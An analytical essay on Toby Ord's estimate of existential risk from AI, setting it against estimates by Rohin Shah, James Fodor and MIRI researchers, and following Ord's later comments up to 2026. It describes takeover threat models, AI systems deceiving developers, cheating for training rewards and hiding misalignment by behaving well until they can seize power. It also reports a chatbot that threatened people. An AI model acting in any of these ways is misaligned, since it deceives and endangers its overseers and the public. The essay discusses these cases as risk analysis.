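If the alignment field grows, an earlier arrival of AGI reduces the total work done by a larger proportion than it reduces the time available. Suppose again that 50 people were working on alignment in 2020 and that the field grows by 10% a year. It would have done about 2,300 person-years of work by 2038 and about 24,000 by 2061, the year by which researchers in the 2016 survey gave AGI a 50% chance. If AGI came in 2038 instead of 2061, the field would have had more than two-fifths of the time but done less than a tenth of the work.

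The three levels of response can show what this does to the risk. Suppose that, if AGI comes this century, there is a 20% chance that it comes early, and that a weak response is then much more likely. These inputs are also invented, but they average out to the same chances as before:

| When AGI arrives | Chance, if it arrives this century | Strong response | Moderate response | Weak response | Conditional risk |
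|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30.4% |
| Late | 80% | 35% | 55% | 10% | 17.4% |
| Either | 100% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

If the forecaster learned that AGI was certain to arrive early, the total would rise from 10% to about 30%. Certainty that AGI is coming would by itself double the risk to 20%, because the forecaster had given AGI only a 50% chance. The weaker response would add the other 10 points. The 30% figure may still be too low, since the example assumes that a strong response protects people just as well when it has had only a few years to work.

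Delay has the opposite effect. If people could turn every early arrival into a late one without changing the chance that AGI comes this century, the conditional risk would fall to 17.4% and the total to 8.7%. A commenter under Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) argued that more people should be trying to lengthen the time available, because the sooner AI arrives, the less likely anyone is to have solved alignment.

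Ord himself connects an early arrival with a weak response. The essay is about transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Wiblin, summarising a 2026 interview with Ord, describes the arrival of such AI as the deadline for alignment. Ord's median date is 2038, but he gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival because it would come "while we are least prepared".

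But more time doesn't guarantee a better response. Ord points out that if many years pass without the changes that people worried about AI predicted, the public may stop taking them seriously, and they could have less influence in 2035 than they have now. On the other hand, AI may have caused enough unemployment by then for the public to demand regulation that no government would consider today. The quality of the research may also matter as much as the quantity. In 2020, Ord accepted that a given amount of safety research might achieve more once people knew what form AGI would take. Research done shortly before AGI arrives could therefore achieve more per hour than research done decades earlier, which would make an early arrival somewhat less damaging than an estimate based only on researcher-years.

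Some parts of a response can't be hurried. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to having a real effect, so on his timeline for transformative AI, a new book has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late. Building a field of research takes longer. Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years before writing the essay, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. If transformative AI had arrived three years after that meeting, very few of them would have been available to help.

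## Other views on how to report the risk and how far effort can lower it

Ord estimated what he expects to happen, which is less useful to someone deciding whether to become an AI safety researcher or to fund one. That person wants to know what would happen if nobody made the extra effort. This is probably the best reason for leaving the effort out of the estimate, as Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, did when he gave his own estimate of 1 in 10.

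### Shah's one in ten

In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, AI Impacts' transcript of an August 2019 interview, the researcher Asya Bergal asked Shah how likely it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us". Shah said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he felt he was being far too confident.

Later in the interview he described the world he had in mind, in which the AI safety field has vanished but its past work remains. Conscientious AI researchers who would care about safety even without the effective altruism movement are still there, and they notice failures and correct them. The summary that AI Impacts published with the transcript describes this as no additional intervention from "current longtermists", which here mainly means people who work on AI safety because they give great weight to humanity's long-term future.

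Shah was also thinking of a narrower disaster than Ord, one caused by AI systems that pursue goals of their own against people. The summary gives his 90% as the chance that such systems do not cause human extinction. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, described it more loosely as a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Wei Dai complained that people were attaching the same 90% to several different claims. He argued that if the figure were right for all of them, there would be almost no chance of AI ruining the future without killing everyone, which seemed to him much too strong. Shah replied that the narrow version was the best one, and that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%.

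| | Ord's 1 in 10 | Shah's 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe, including survival without control of the future | Human extinction |
| Cause | Unaligned AI, mainly by takeover | AI pursuing its own goals against people |
| Period | Next hundred years | No stated limit |
| Future safety work by longtermists | As much as Ord expects | None |
| Response from everyone else | As much as Ord expects | As much as Shah expects |

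Shah and Ord use different baselines, as the last row of the table shows. Ord's business as usual keeps the existing safety researchers at work but doesn't let concern rise as the danger grows. Shah's baseline removes the longtermists and lets everybody else respond as much as he thinks they would. He expects them to respond a great deal, because he sees longtermists as one of many groups asking for more care. Many kinds of people take part in any decision as important as building powerful AI, he thinks, and together they usually raise most of the relevant worries.

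After *The Precipice* came out, Michael Aird and Rohin Shah discussed Ord's and Shah's estimates in the comments under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. Shah thought his figure should be compared with Ord's 1 in 5 risk, which is conditional on AGI arriving this century. He said that if longtermists could halve the danger, his own estimate would fall from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 20, or very slightly more if AGI came this century, since people would have less time to prepare. Ord and Shah had both said "1 in 10", but their answers to roughly the same question differed by a factor of four. Shah didn't consider that much of a disagreement, given how uncertain both figures were. He also said that he and William MacAskill gave very different numbers but agreed about most of the underlying considerations, and that he probably had less in common with a random safety researcher who also gave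 a 90% chance of things going well.

Shah told Aird that Ord prefers not to condition risk estimates on anything, because it is usually unclear exactly what the condition means, but that in person Ord had liked the phrase "without action from longtermists". That phrase is clearer than "business as usual" because it specifies whose work to leave out.

Shah's 2019 estimate left out the work of longtermists, which has since become harder to separate from everyone else's. By the time Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and he said that company safety teams were probably the biggest force making AI systems safe on a technical level. Shah himself had come to the company from the longtermist community. His team's work belongs in the baseline if DeepMind would have built a similar team without longtermists, and counts as longtermist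 intervention if not. Nobody can observe which is true, so an estimate of the risk without longtermists becomes less informative as companies hire more of them.

### How much more effort would achieve

Aird also asked Shah what would happen if longtermists did surprisingly much. Shah stressed that his answers were made up and heavily anchored on his original 1 in 10:

| Action by longtermists | Risk, according to Shah |
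|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 |
| As much as he expected | 1 in 20 |
| Much more effort than he expected | 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 |
| Very successful action | 1 in 1,000 |

The expected effort removes 5 percentage points of risk, and a lot more effort removes only another 1 or 2. Aird was surprised that the additional reduction was so small. He wondered whether Shah thought returns already diminished steeply at the current level of effort, or whether Shah expected many people to join the field anyway and do the most useful work first. Shah said the second explanation was closer to his view. He also doubted that a large increase in effort by longtermists would bring a similar increase from everyone else, so total effort would grow less than proportionally even before returns to research began to diminish.

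Ord, by contrast, guessed that halving a risk takes about the same effort at most levels. The extra effort Shah describes cuts the risk by only a fifth to a third. They may not really disagree, because neither said how much effort he meant, and "a lot more" could be much less than doubling everything the world does. Shah's 1 in 1,000 doesn't settle it either, because it is the risk if the work succeeds, which no amount of money or staff guarantees.

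Shah, whom people had cited as an optimist, then raised his estimates. He had realised that he was quite pessimistic about worlds with a discontinuous takeoff, in which AI jumps from below human level to far above it with little in between. Including these worlds added perhaps 5 percentage points to his estimate without longtermists, bringing it to about 15%, and perhaps 4 points to his estimate with them, bringing it to about 9%.

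Combined with a guess Shah made in the 2019 interview, these revisions imply that longtermists' work lowers the risk by a smaller fraction if AI improves suddenly than if it improves gradually. He had guessed a 70% chance of doom, or maybe more, if AI went from below human level to vastly superhuman within a week. If gradual worlds carry a 10% risk without longtermists and sudden ones carry 70%, a 15% average means that sudden worlds have about an 8% chance. For the average with longtermists to be 9%, their work must lower the risk in sudden worlds from 70% to about 53%, while it halves the risk in gradual ones from 10% to 5%. Shah never did this calculation, and his inputs are too rough to support a firm conclusion. But it fits his general view that safety comes from correcting mistakes, which people can't do if they don't survive the first serious one.

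### A separate figure for each scenario

A commenter under *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* drew a different lesson from Ord's decision to include society's response, writing that people should more often discuss the risk in different scenarios and give the probability of each scenario. Examples were Ord's expected trajectory, a better one in which society acts more wisely, and a worse one in which it makes major mistakes. Society's choices shape the future, so a forecast can't be entirely separated from them.

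Separate estimates for each scenario would make disagreements much easier to find. Suppose one forecaster thinks that alignment is easy and that people will neglect it, while another thinks that it is hard and that people will try very hard. Both might report 10%, and nobody would know that they disagreed about the difficulty of alignment and the effort people will make. With scenario estimates, a government would also have some idea of what it could gain by acting, and readers would know how to revise the total when they learn which scenario they are in.

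The danger is that people will leave out the probabilities. Take two forecasters who agree that the risk is 5% after a strong response, 9% after a moderate one and 20% after a weak one. The first gives those responses chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second gives them 10%, 30% and 60%:

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 9% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.7%

0.1 × 5% + 0.3 × 9% + 0.6 × 20% = 15.2%

The two forecasters give identical risk figures for the three scenarios, but the second thinks a catastrophe is about twice as likely as the first does. If forecasters publish only the scenario figures, an optimist can quote the 5% and a campaigner the 20% without either saying what is likely to happen. Including the probability of each scenario takes more space, but it loses no information because anyone can still calculate the single forecast.

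Ord could fairly object to a long table of scenarios. Each scenario would need the kind of definition he found missing from "business as usual", so three scenarios would mean three vague conditions instead of one. A forecaster would also have to supply six numbers on a subject where even one is a rough guess. But these problems don't rule out giving a second figure. Ord did something close to this for the total risk, giving separate figures for a weak response and a very good one alongside his best guess. Similar figures for AI, however rough, would have saved his readers a lot of guesswork.

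### Fodor's one in two thousand

James Fodor argued in a 2020 essay that Ord greatly overestimates the danger from AI. Fodor broke the catastrophe into four steps and gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it had happened:

- people build AGI within the next century (50%)
- the AGI gains the power to dominate humanity (10%)
- it has a reason to do so (10%)
- it kills everyone or keeps its dominance permanently (10%)

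0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor's estimate is 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's. Fodor said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, but he thought that others could at least inspect his method. Ord had written that his estimates drew on more than the book's arguments, because he knew more about the risks than would fit in a few pages. Fodor found this explanation unsatisfying because the book has more than 400 pages.

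Fodor doubted that intelligence alone would let an AI system gain power. He argued that humans came to dominate the planet through cooperation and accumulated knowledge, and that individual intelligence had hardly changed in 10,000 years. Hitler and Stalin, Ord's own examples of people who gained power through words, were not the greatest minds of their generation. They took over existing institutions by winning loyalty and inspiring fear, which Fodor thought would be very hard for a system without a body. Its human agents might take the power for themselves.

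Fodor thought Ord's argument about motive applied mainly to systems that maximise a reward. People often settle for a good enough result, follow habits and avoid risks, and an AI might do the same. An AI might also be a simulation of a human brain, and its builders could teach it values much as parents teach children. Fodor also saw no reason to assume that an AI that took control would keep the same goals for ever, so its rule might eventually become tolerable or end.

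None of this relies on people noticing problems in AI systems and fixing them. Fodor comes closest when he suggests raising simulated brains well. In contrast, two of the five steps in his estimate for engineered pandemics are that governments fail to contain the outbreak and that scientists fail to find a treatment or vaccine in time. Those two steps lower the pandemic estimate by a factor of 100. He could have lowered his AI estimate further by adding a step in which developers fail to correct the system.

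Shah strongly disagreed with Fodor in the comments. He thought an AI could form social relationships through a laptop screen, as everyone else was doing during the Covid pandemic. He also thought there was less than a 1% chance that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate people would later change its mind and let them go. But he agreed that Ord's argument about reward was weak. He preferred the argument that the usual way of building AI, which is to give it a fixed objective, would be dangerous if the AI were capable enough.

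Using Fodor's steps, Shah got about 1%. He then said that he expected many AI systems, not one that seized power alone, and that the steps should allow for a large share of them acting together. He put the chance of AGI at 80%, of such a group successfully seizing power at about 10%, and of the seizure being permanent at 99%, which comes to about 8%. His two estimates, made on the same day, differed by a factor of eight because he described the route differently. A chain of steps leaves out any route its author didn't think of, so it tends to give a low estimate.

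Fodor's result also depends heavily on what probability "unlikely" stands for. If each of his last three steps had a 30% chance instead of 10%, the total would rise 27-fold, to about 1.4%. To reach Ord's conditional risk of 20%, each step would need a chance of about 58%. Ord could reasonably say that 58% isn't extreme for these steps, since a system that outperforms people in almost every task would presumably be good at persuading them, and criminals already hire helpers who have never met them. Fodor could say that giving all three steps a 58% chance needs more argument than Ord gave.

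Fodor's doubts about deep learning, the method behind most current AI, have held up poorly. He had argued, among other things, that it could not generalise beyond a specific task. Shah replied with a prediction that within five years AI would work well in areas with no clear measure of success, and added in March 2023 that ChatGPT had shown this in about half that time. But Fodor had already given AGI a 50% chance, the same as Ord. If he now considered it certain, his total risk estimate would only double, to 1 in 1,000.

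### Whether developers would correct the problems

Shah expects the risk to be low because people will correct problems as they appear. In 2019 his main reason was that AI would probably improve gradually and fail in minor ways before it failed in disastrous ones. He expected that an AI would have to deceive people to cause extinction, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system deceiving people first. Developers would then investigate and fix the cause, since nobody wants to build unaligned AI and extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

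Shah pointed to fairness as an example. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a large research effort followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example gives his case mixed support, since it shows that researchers will work on a visible problem but also that companies will keep selling the product while they do.

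Shah identified the likely source of disagreement in his newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. He thought AI researchers would solve the problems, while others expected a "bandaid fix that doesn't scale". A colleague who read the interview worried that people might notice deception early but wrongly believe they had fixed it. If a real fix took much longer than an apparent one, only one person in charge of a big team would need to make that mistake. Shah answered that shareholders, governments, laws, public opinion and the rest of the team would constrain such a person, but accepted that the scenario could happen.

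They also argued about competition. Shah thought the nuclear arms race was a poor guide to AI, because a country could build the first bomb without destroying itself, whereas a dangerous AI would threaten whoever deployed it. Aird raised Ord's argument that each country bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and so has too little reason to be careful. Shah agreed, and said this was why he worked on alignment, but he thought it showed only that the risk would be higher than it should be. In his view, a sensible world would keep the risk well below 1%, so even a 10% risk would mean that governments and companies were being far too careless.

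Shah still held most of this view in December 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, although several arguments made it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. One popular argument is that developers will accidentally reward AI systems for deceiving them. Shah agreed that this could easily happen, but said that developers would train systems on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, not a year. He would expect such a system to learn to cheat for a good score at the end of the week, which is very different from wanting to take over the world. He said the system might generalise from one to the other, but he didn't think that was the natural prediction.

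Shah was less reassuring about the companies. He advised people outside them to think of AI companies as apathetic about safety, neither hostile nor eager. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage several of the others. A company could therefore do many useful things for safety, but only a few at a time. If AI began to speed up AI research, he expected technical safety research largely to keep up, because the two kinds of work are so similar, but he thought governance might well fall behind. His optimism is therefore mostly about the part of the response that companies have their own reasons to carry out.

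### Too hard for the expected effort

Other people think Ord was much too hopeful. In the LessWrong discussion *Toby Ord’s likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, a user asked why Ord's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was so low compared with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Several people objected to the question. One pointed out that in a survey of people working on long-term AI risk, the average answer was closer to Ord's than to MIRI's. Another asked how anyone would react to a 10% chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth in 2082.

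The person who had asked the question accepted that a 10% risk would justify spending much more on alignment research. But that was no argument against stronger measures, such as regulation that made AGI impossible to develop. The response people expect affects both their estimate of the risk and the response they consider sufficient. Funding a great deal of good research makes sense if it will probably work, but barely changes the outcome if it almost certainly won't work in time and companies continue towards AGI.

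Yudkowsky is close to the second position. One participant recalled that he had written of doubling humanity's chances from a fraction of 1%. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critical review *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* notes that they mean the title literally. They think anyone who builds AGI with anything like present methods and knowledge will kill everyone, however careful they are.

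They also doubt that people will respond well to the warnings. David Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes their claim that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. He answers that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse and the Y2K computer bug, and that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But Y2K doesn't clearly support either side, because programmers spent years repairing software beforehand. The catastrophe may not have come because the warning was wrong or because people acted on it. Ord expects people to respond to AI somewhat as those programmers did. The response to leaded petrol is closer to what he should fear, since governments banned it only decades after doctors first warned them.

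Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks the effort is going in the wrong direction. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why teaching AI right from wrong could get everyone killed* (2026), he believes that any preferences an AI has about the world, even good ones, will become distorted as it repeatedly improves itself and will lead to a violent takeover once it is powerful enough. He thinks the only safe design is an AI that has no such preferences, defers entirely to its operators, and doesn't mind if they change it or switch it off. He says no AI company is working on that. If he is right, a tenfold increase in the research that companies already do might lower the risk very little, even if it amounted to the "substantial efforts" Ord assumes.

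Ord's answer to people with different estimates is that it may not take much evidence to move from one to the other, as he said of 2% and 10%. This is a good answer to Shah but a poor one to Yudkowsky. Starting from Ord's conditional risk of 20%, evidence about five times as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one would bring him to Shah's original 5%. Reaching Fodor's conditional risk of 0.1% would take evidence about 250 times as likely in a safe world. Moving up to a 99.5% chance of doom would take evidence about 800 times as likely in a doomed world.

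Fodor's and Yudkowsky's estimates also fall outside the wide range that Ord considered realistic for a starting guess, so Ord could say that each needs strong evidence. Shah makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky. He accepts Yudkowsky's worldview as a reason to think that misaligned goals are plausible, but can't see how it makes them extremely likely.

### How steeply the risk falls

These people disagree partly about how much conditional risk falls as effort increases. Shah expects the first efforts to halve it and later ones to do much less. The two-bullet image suggests that Ord also expected the response to halve the risk, perhaps from about 40% to 20%, so he and Shah may agree quite closely about how effective a serious effort is. They differ more about how dangerous AGI would be without such an effort, which depends largely on what companies and ordinary AI researchers will do for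 their own reasons.

Fodor's estimate is so low that effort could remove very little risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is very high, and that no likely level of effort will remove much of it until people learn far more or decide not to build AGI. This can happen if partial solutions are worthless. Suppose that aligning AGI takes at least 100,000 person-years of good research. Raising the total from 10,000 to 20,000 would then not lower the risk.

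But nobody knows the required amount, which makes the extreme view harder to defend. Someone who thinks it could be 15,000 or 150,000 should expect an increase from 10,000 to 20,000 to do some good, because it might be enough. People can conclude that extra research hardly matters only if they are confident that the requirement is far beyond anything people will manage or, like Harms, that most of the research is of the wrong kind. Ord's 20% allows for the possibility that the extreme view is right, but he would need a much better argument to treat it as nearly certain.

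Some evidence could help decide between these views before AGI arrives. Shah's view would look better if developers corrected deception in one model and it didn't return in more capable ones, even in situations unlike those used to correct it. If each correction worked only until the next model deceived in another way, that would favor Yudkowsky's view. Shah said that studies of how people handled earlier technologies, or of how AI researchers deal with problems now, could change his mind about whether the field would fix problems by default. Researchers could compare how quickly companies repair faults that annoy customers and faults that only a safety team would notice. A large difference would suggest that commercial incentives supply much less of the necessary effort than Shah assumed in 2019.

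The pace of progress also matters, because gradual improvement gives developers time to learn from small failures. A sudden jump would move Shah much closer to the pessimists' view. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a LessWrong post by someone who disagrees with him about how hard alignment is, Shah's team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. That is sensible if the problems arrive in order and leave time to solve each one, but far too short if the decisive problem needs decades of work and gives no useful warning.

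Shah told 80,000 Hours that the good behaviour of current AI systems did little to reassure him, because he had always been worried about systems too capable for people to supervise, and those don't exist yet. At some point AI systems will become able to take over, and the methods that kept them safe before then will have to keep working afterwards. A misaligned system that could recognise that point would have a strong reason to behave well until then, so a long run of good behaviour is roughly what both Shah and Yudkowsky would expect to see.

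## Ord's later comments, 2024 to 2026

Since *The Precipice* came out, the question people have asked Ord most often is how the risks have changed. He answered at length in "The Precipice Revisited", a talk at an EA Global conference on 4 February 2024. The talk covered about five years of developments, because he had finished the book well before its publication. For AI, he picked out three developments: language models had replaced game-playing agents at the front of the field, the largest technology companies had begun to race each other, and the public and governments had started to take the danger seriously.

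### From game players to language models

In 2019, the systems that seemed closest to AGI learned to play games by reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess, shogi and Go. A system like this keeps working to win however hard its opponent tries to stop it, so it was easy to imagine a more general version treating humanity as the opponent. It also had no information about human values. Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a program that fires one cluster of pixels at another has no information that this represents killing, just as it has none when it takes a knight in chess.

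Ord said that the takeover scenario he had focused on in the book no longer applied directly, because language models learn mainly by predicting text and are not inherently agents. The models had also been trained on something like a trillion words, many of them about people judging what other people do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had predicted that AI would learn about human values in this way. Ord concluded that the difficulty was now making an AI system care about ethics, rather than giving it enough information about the subject.

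This eases only Ord's 2020 worry that nobody could specify human values. A confidence trickster also knows what his victims value.

Ord hoped that the first companies to build AGI might make a version that wasn't an agent and use it to work on agent safety. Governments might also outlaw advanced agents while letting people benefit from other systems. Both ideas require people to hold back from building agents, and Ord already expected that people would be able to build powerful ones from language models.

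He also thought that language models might give people more time. The range of human ability is special for these models because they learn from text that humans wrote, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would pass quickly through that range because nothing about it is special. Ord suggested that the models might improve quickly to about the human level and then level off, or continue more slowly once developers found another way to train them. However, the models needed so much computing power that nobody could run an AGI lab as a nonprofit any longer. The labs had come to depend on corporate partners who wanted products quickly and more control over the research.

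Some of the good news has since weakened. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord described how developers now train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model tries a problem repeatedly, and each success makes it more likely to produce similar answers. Ord's 2020 argument started from this method, reinforcement learning. Developers are once more rewarding AI for reaching a goal, although the new systems know far more about human values than AlphaZero did.

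### The race and the alarm

OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic were already racing in the first years after the book. Ord said that in 2023 Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to go after Google's search business, and released a powerful but badly misaligned chatbot. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it, and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thought it was simulating a character who makes threats, not seeking vengeance. Google responded to the competition by merging its two AI labs and putting ever larger language models into its products.

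Ord worried that these big companies understood the dangers of advanced AI less well than the labs did. He also worried that the companies might push the labs into riskier releases, resist helpful regulation, and make it much harder for a lab to stop if its staff thought a system was becoming too dangerous.

The chatbot's threats were very close to the kind of warning Ord had hoped for in 2020, since they were public, alarming and almost harmless. Microsoft suppressed the behaviour and kept competing. This is some evidence that companies will fix an embarrassing fault, but not that a warning will make them slow down.

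Governments reacted more strongly than companies. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China, and ChatGPT appeared a month later. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, said publicly that they were deeply concerned about what they had helped create. They then joined many other AI experts in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, made a similar statement.

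That autumn, President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, and Britain held an international summit at which 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain and the United States also founded AI safety institutes. Ord called this an amazing shift in only 16 months.

Governments had paid attention sooner than one would have expected from his remarks in 2020, whatever became of these measures later. But not all of the activity was clearly about safety. The chip controls showed that the United States was serious about who gets the computing power for advanced AI, but they were also part of its competition with China.

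### How far a rounded number can move

Ord thought the shift to language models had quite mixed effects, racing was bad, and better governance was good. He saw "no clear direction for the overall risk" from AI. He told his listeners that his old estimates were all rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and that none had moved that far.

A risk can change a great deal without moving that far. Suppose that Ord would only ever write 1 in 3, 1 in 10 or 1 in 30. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway points around 1 in 10 are:

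√(1/10 × 1/30) ≈ 6%

√(1/10 × 1/3) ≈ 18%

If Ord rounds to powers of ten, he would write 1 in 10 for any estimate between about 3% and 32%. The response he assumed in 2020 probably halves the risk from AI, so if effort had not increased at all, his estimate might have risen from 10% to about 20%. Rounded this way, it would still be 1 in 10. His remark is therefore very weak evidence about whether people were responding as well as he had expected.

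### Good decisions and good luck

In the same talk, Ord called a drop in estimated risk causal when people lower the risk itself, as they did by cutting carbon emissions, and evidential when they discover that the risk was always lower than they had thought.

His evidential example was the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. When he wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of even more. It has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Scientists learned that the most extreme possibilities, which had accounted for much of the existential risk, were less likely, though the climate's sensitivity itself had not changed.

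Ord didn't sort the AI developments in this way, but one of his answers in 2025 shows how he would have classified the shift to language models. He told 80,000 Hours that people had been "gifted" a relatively good situation, because the easiest route to general AI turned out to be imitating human text. Nobody had chosen that route for the sake of safety. He thought that such technological accidents had affected safety more than anything people had done on purpose, and that people didn't recognise this enough. If so, the fall in risk from language models is evidential, because the shift to them makes AGI less dangerous at any given level of effort but doesn't show that people are making more effort.

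Companies increased the danger by choosing to race, and their choice is also evidence about how they behave. Ord said in 2025 that he had seen signs that they would ultimately cut corners to win, which makes a weak response more likely in future. Governance is harder to classify as a cause or as evidence. A declaration or a new institute lowers the risk only if it leads developers to act differently. Until then, it is mainly evidence that governments may do more.

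Good luck can hide a poor response. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate Ord's estimate, the conditional risk was 10% after a strong response, 18% after a moderate one and 40% after a weak one. Suppose that language models cut each of these by a quarter, while racing changes the chances of the three responses from 30%, 50% and 20% to 15%, 40% and 45%. The conditional risk is then:

0.15 × 7.5% + 0.40 × 13.5% + 0.45 × 30% ≈ 20%

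That is the same as before, so with a 50% chance of AGI the forecaster would again report 10%. But the chance of a weak response has more than doubled. An unchanged estimate could therefore mean that little has changed, or that people have responded worse than expected and the technology has turned out to be less dangerous than expected.

### Paying for intelligence at every use

By 2025, Ord thought that AI had changed again in a way that mattered for governance. Developers had improved language models mostly by using more computation to train them, but now they were using much more at inference, when the finished model answers a question. Ord compared training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee spends on a task. With more time, a model can draft a client's report, criticise it and revise it before anyone sees it, instead of writing it in a single attempt.

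Ord told 80,000 Hours that the returns from bigger training runs seemed to have fallen. GPT-4.5 had used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and OpenAI was reportedly disappointed with it, although he acknowledged that not everyone agreed. He also said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. The error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation reduces it by only about 11%.

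Inference also took a lot of compute. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

A developer pays for a larger training run once, but someone has to pay for extra inference each time the model is used. Ord supposed that a system able to transform the world would need 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. If developers got the whole improvement from inference, a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

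That could help people to prepare, because powerful AI would spread as its price fell instead of reaching everyone on the day a company released it. Wiblin suggested that researchers might be able to study a dangerous system while it was still too expensive to run in the numbers it would need to take over. Ord imagined somebody spending $6 million on a six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence for the United Nations General Assembly. In 2020 he had expected people to act once they saw unmistakable signs of AI's power, and such a demonstration would provide one.

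But its owners would probably be the first to see it. A company could run its best model for its own purposes at enormous expense, or its government might want to, and nobody outside would know. Ord noted that existing rules and voluntary commitments often covered only released models, so he wanted governments to ask for more transparency about the models companies use internally.

Inference also weakens rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Someone could take a model below the limit and give it a million times the usual inference for a single important task. That would use only as much computation as a million ordinary users, so an inspector checking total use might not notice it. Ord didn't think training thresholds could fix this problem. He had more hope for rules that track where the chips are and require cloud providers to know their customers.

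So the change made a response more likely, because people might get a longer and clearer warning, but it weakened one of the simplest rules they could have used. Ord said "I'm not sure" when 80,000 Hours asked in the same interview whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down.

### A forecast that allows people to stop

Ord's comments in July 2026 were mostly about timing. He told 80,000 Hours that his median date for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038, and that he was 80% confident it would take between about three years and more than a hundred.

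Like his risk estimate, this forecast takes into account what he thinks people will do. He gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI won't exist by 2040 because people have decided not to build it, perhaps under a treaty. If it would otherwise have been built in those futures, the chance that people could build it by 2040 is at least 10 percentage points higher than the chance that they will.

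Ord complained that many forecasters give only the first figure, by assuming business as usual and asking when people could build advanced AI if they wanted to. In 2020 he had made much the same complaint about risk estimates. His new objection was that these forecasters can never find out that they were wrong. If 2040 comes without transformative AI, they can say that a moratorium or a cautious company prevented it.

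Wiblin defended forecasts of when AI could arrive. He said people need them because by then they must have found a way to make AI safe or agreed not to build it. Ord answered that the expected date still matters to an alignment researcher choosing between small improvements to current methods and a new approach that may take ten years. If governments are likely to delay AI, the slower project has a better chance of being ready in time.

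The two kinds of forecast suit different people. A government deciding whether it needs a treaty would be wrong to rely on a date that already factors in the possibility of one.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

Ord now wanted a treaty. He had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More recently, he had signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. He preferred the word "moratorium" because "pause" suggests that work will automatically resume when the time is up. He thought humanity should decide not to build such systems for the foreseeable future, and that later generations could lift the ban if they found good reason to.

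Ord based his case partly on the Asilomar principle of commensurate care and resources. He told 80,000 Hours that the labs' alignment teams had only about ten people each in 2023. Even a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, more than died in the Second World War, yet far fewer people were working to prevent it than would work on a war effort. He used the 1% as an illustration, not a new estimate. He also thought a few companies had no right to create superintelligence against the wishes of most of humanity.

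Ord hadn't decided exactly what a moratorium should forbid. Governments might cap what AI can do or how much it improves each year. They might also limit how much computation a company can devote to having AI do AI research. Inspectors could check that limit fairly easily, at least in Western companies.

That last idea concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Ord thought it would probably not cause an explosion in AI's abilities, but he considered one credible and saw four dangers even in a smaller acceleration:

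- AI may speed up work on its own abilities more than it speeds up alignment and governance.
- A misaligned system could pass its goals on to the systems it helps to build.
- Society could miss the manageable accidents that would have taught it to be careful.
- The first company to speed up could gain a huge lead, which would encourage racing and concentrate power.

At least two of these would weaken the response that his 1 in 10 estimate assumes, because people would have less time to act and would have seen fewer reasons to act.

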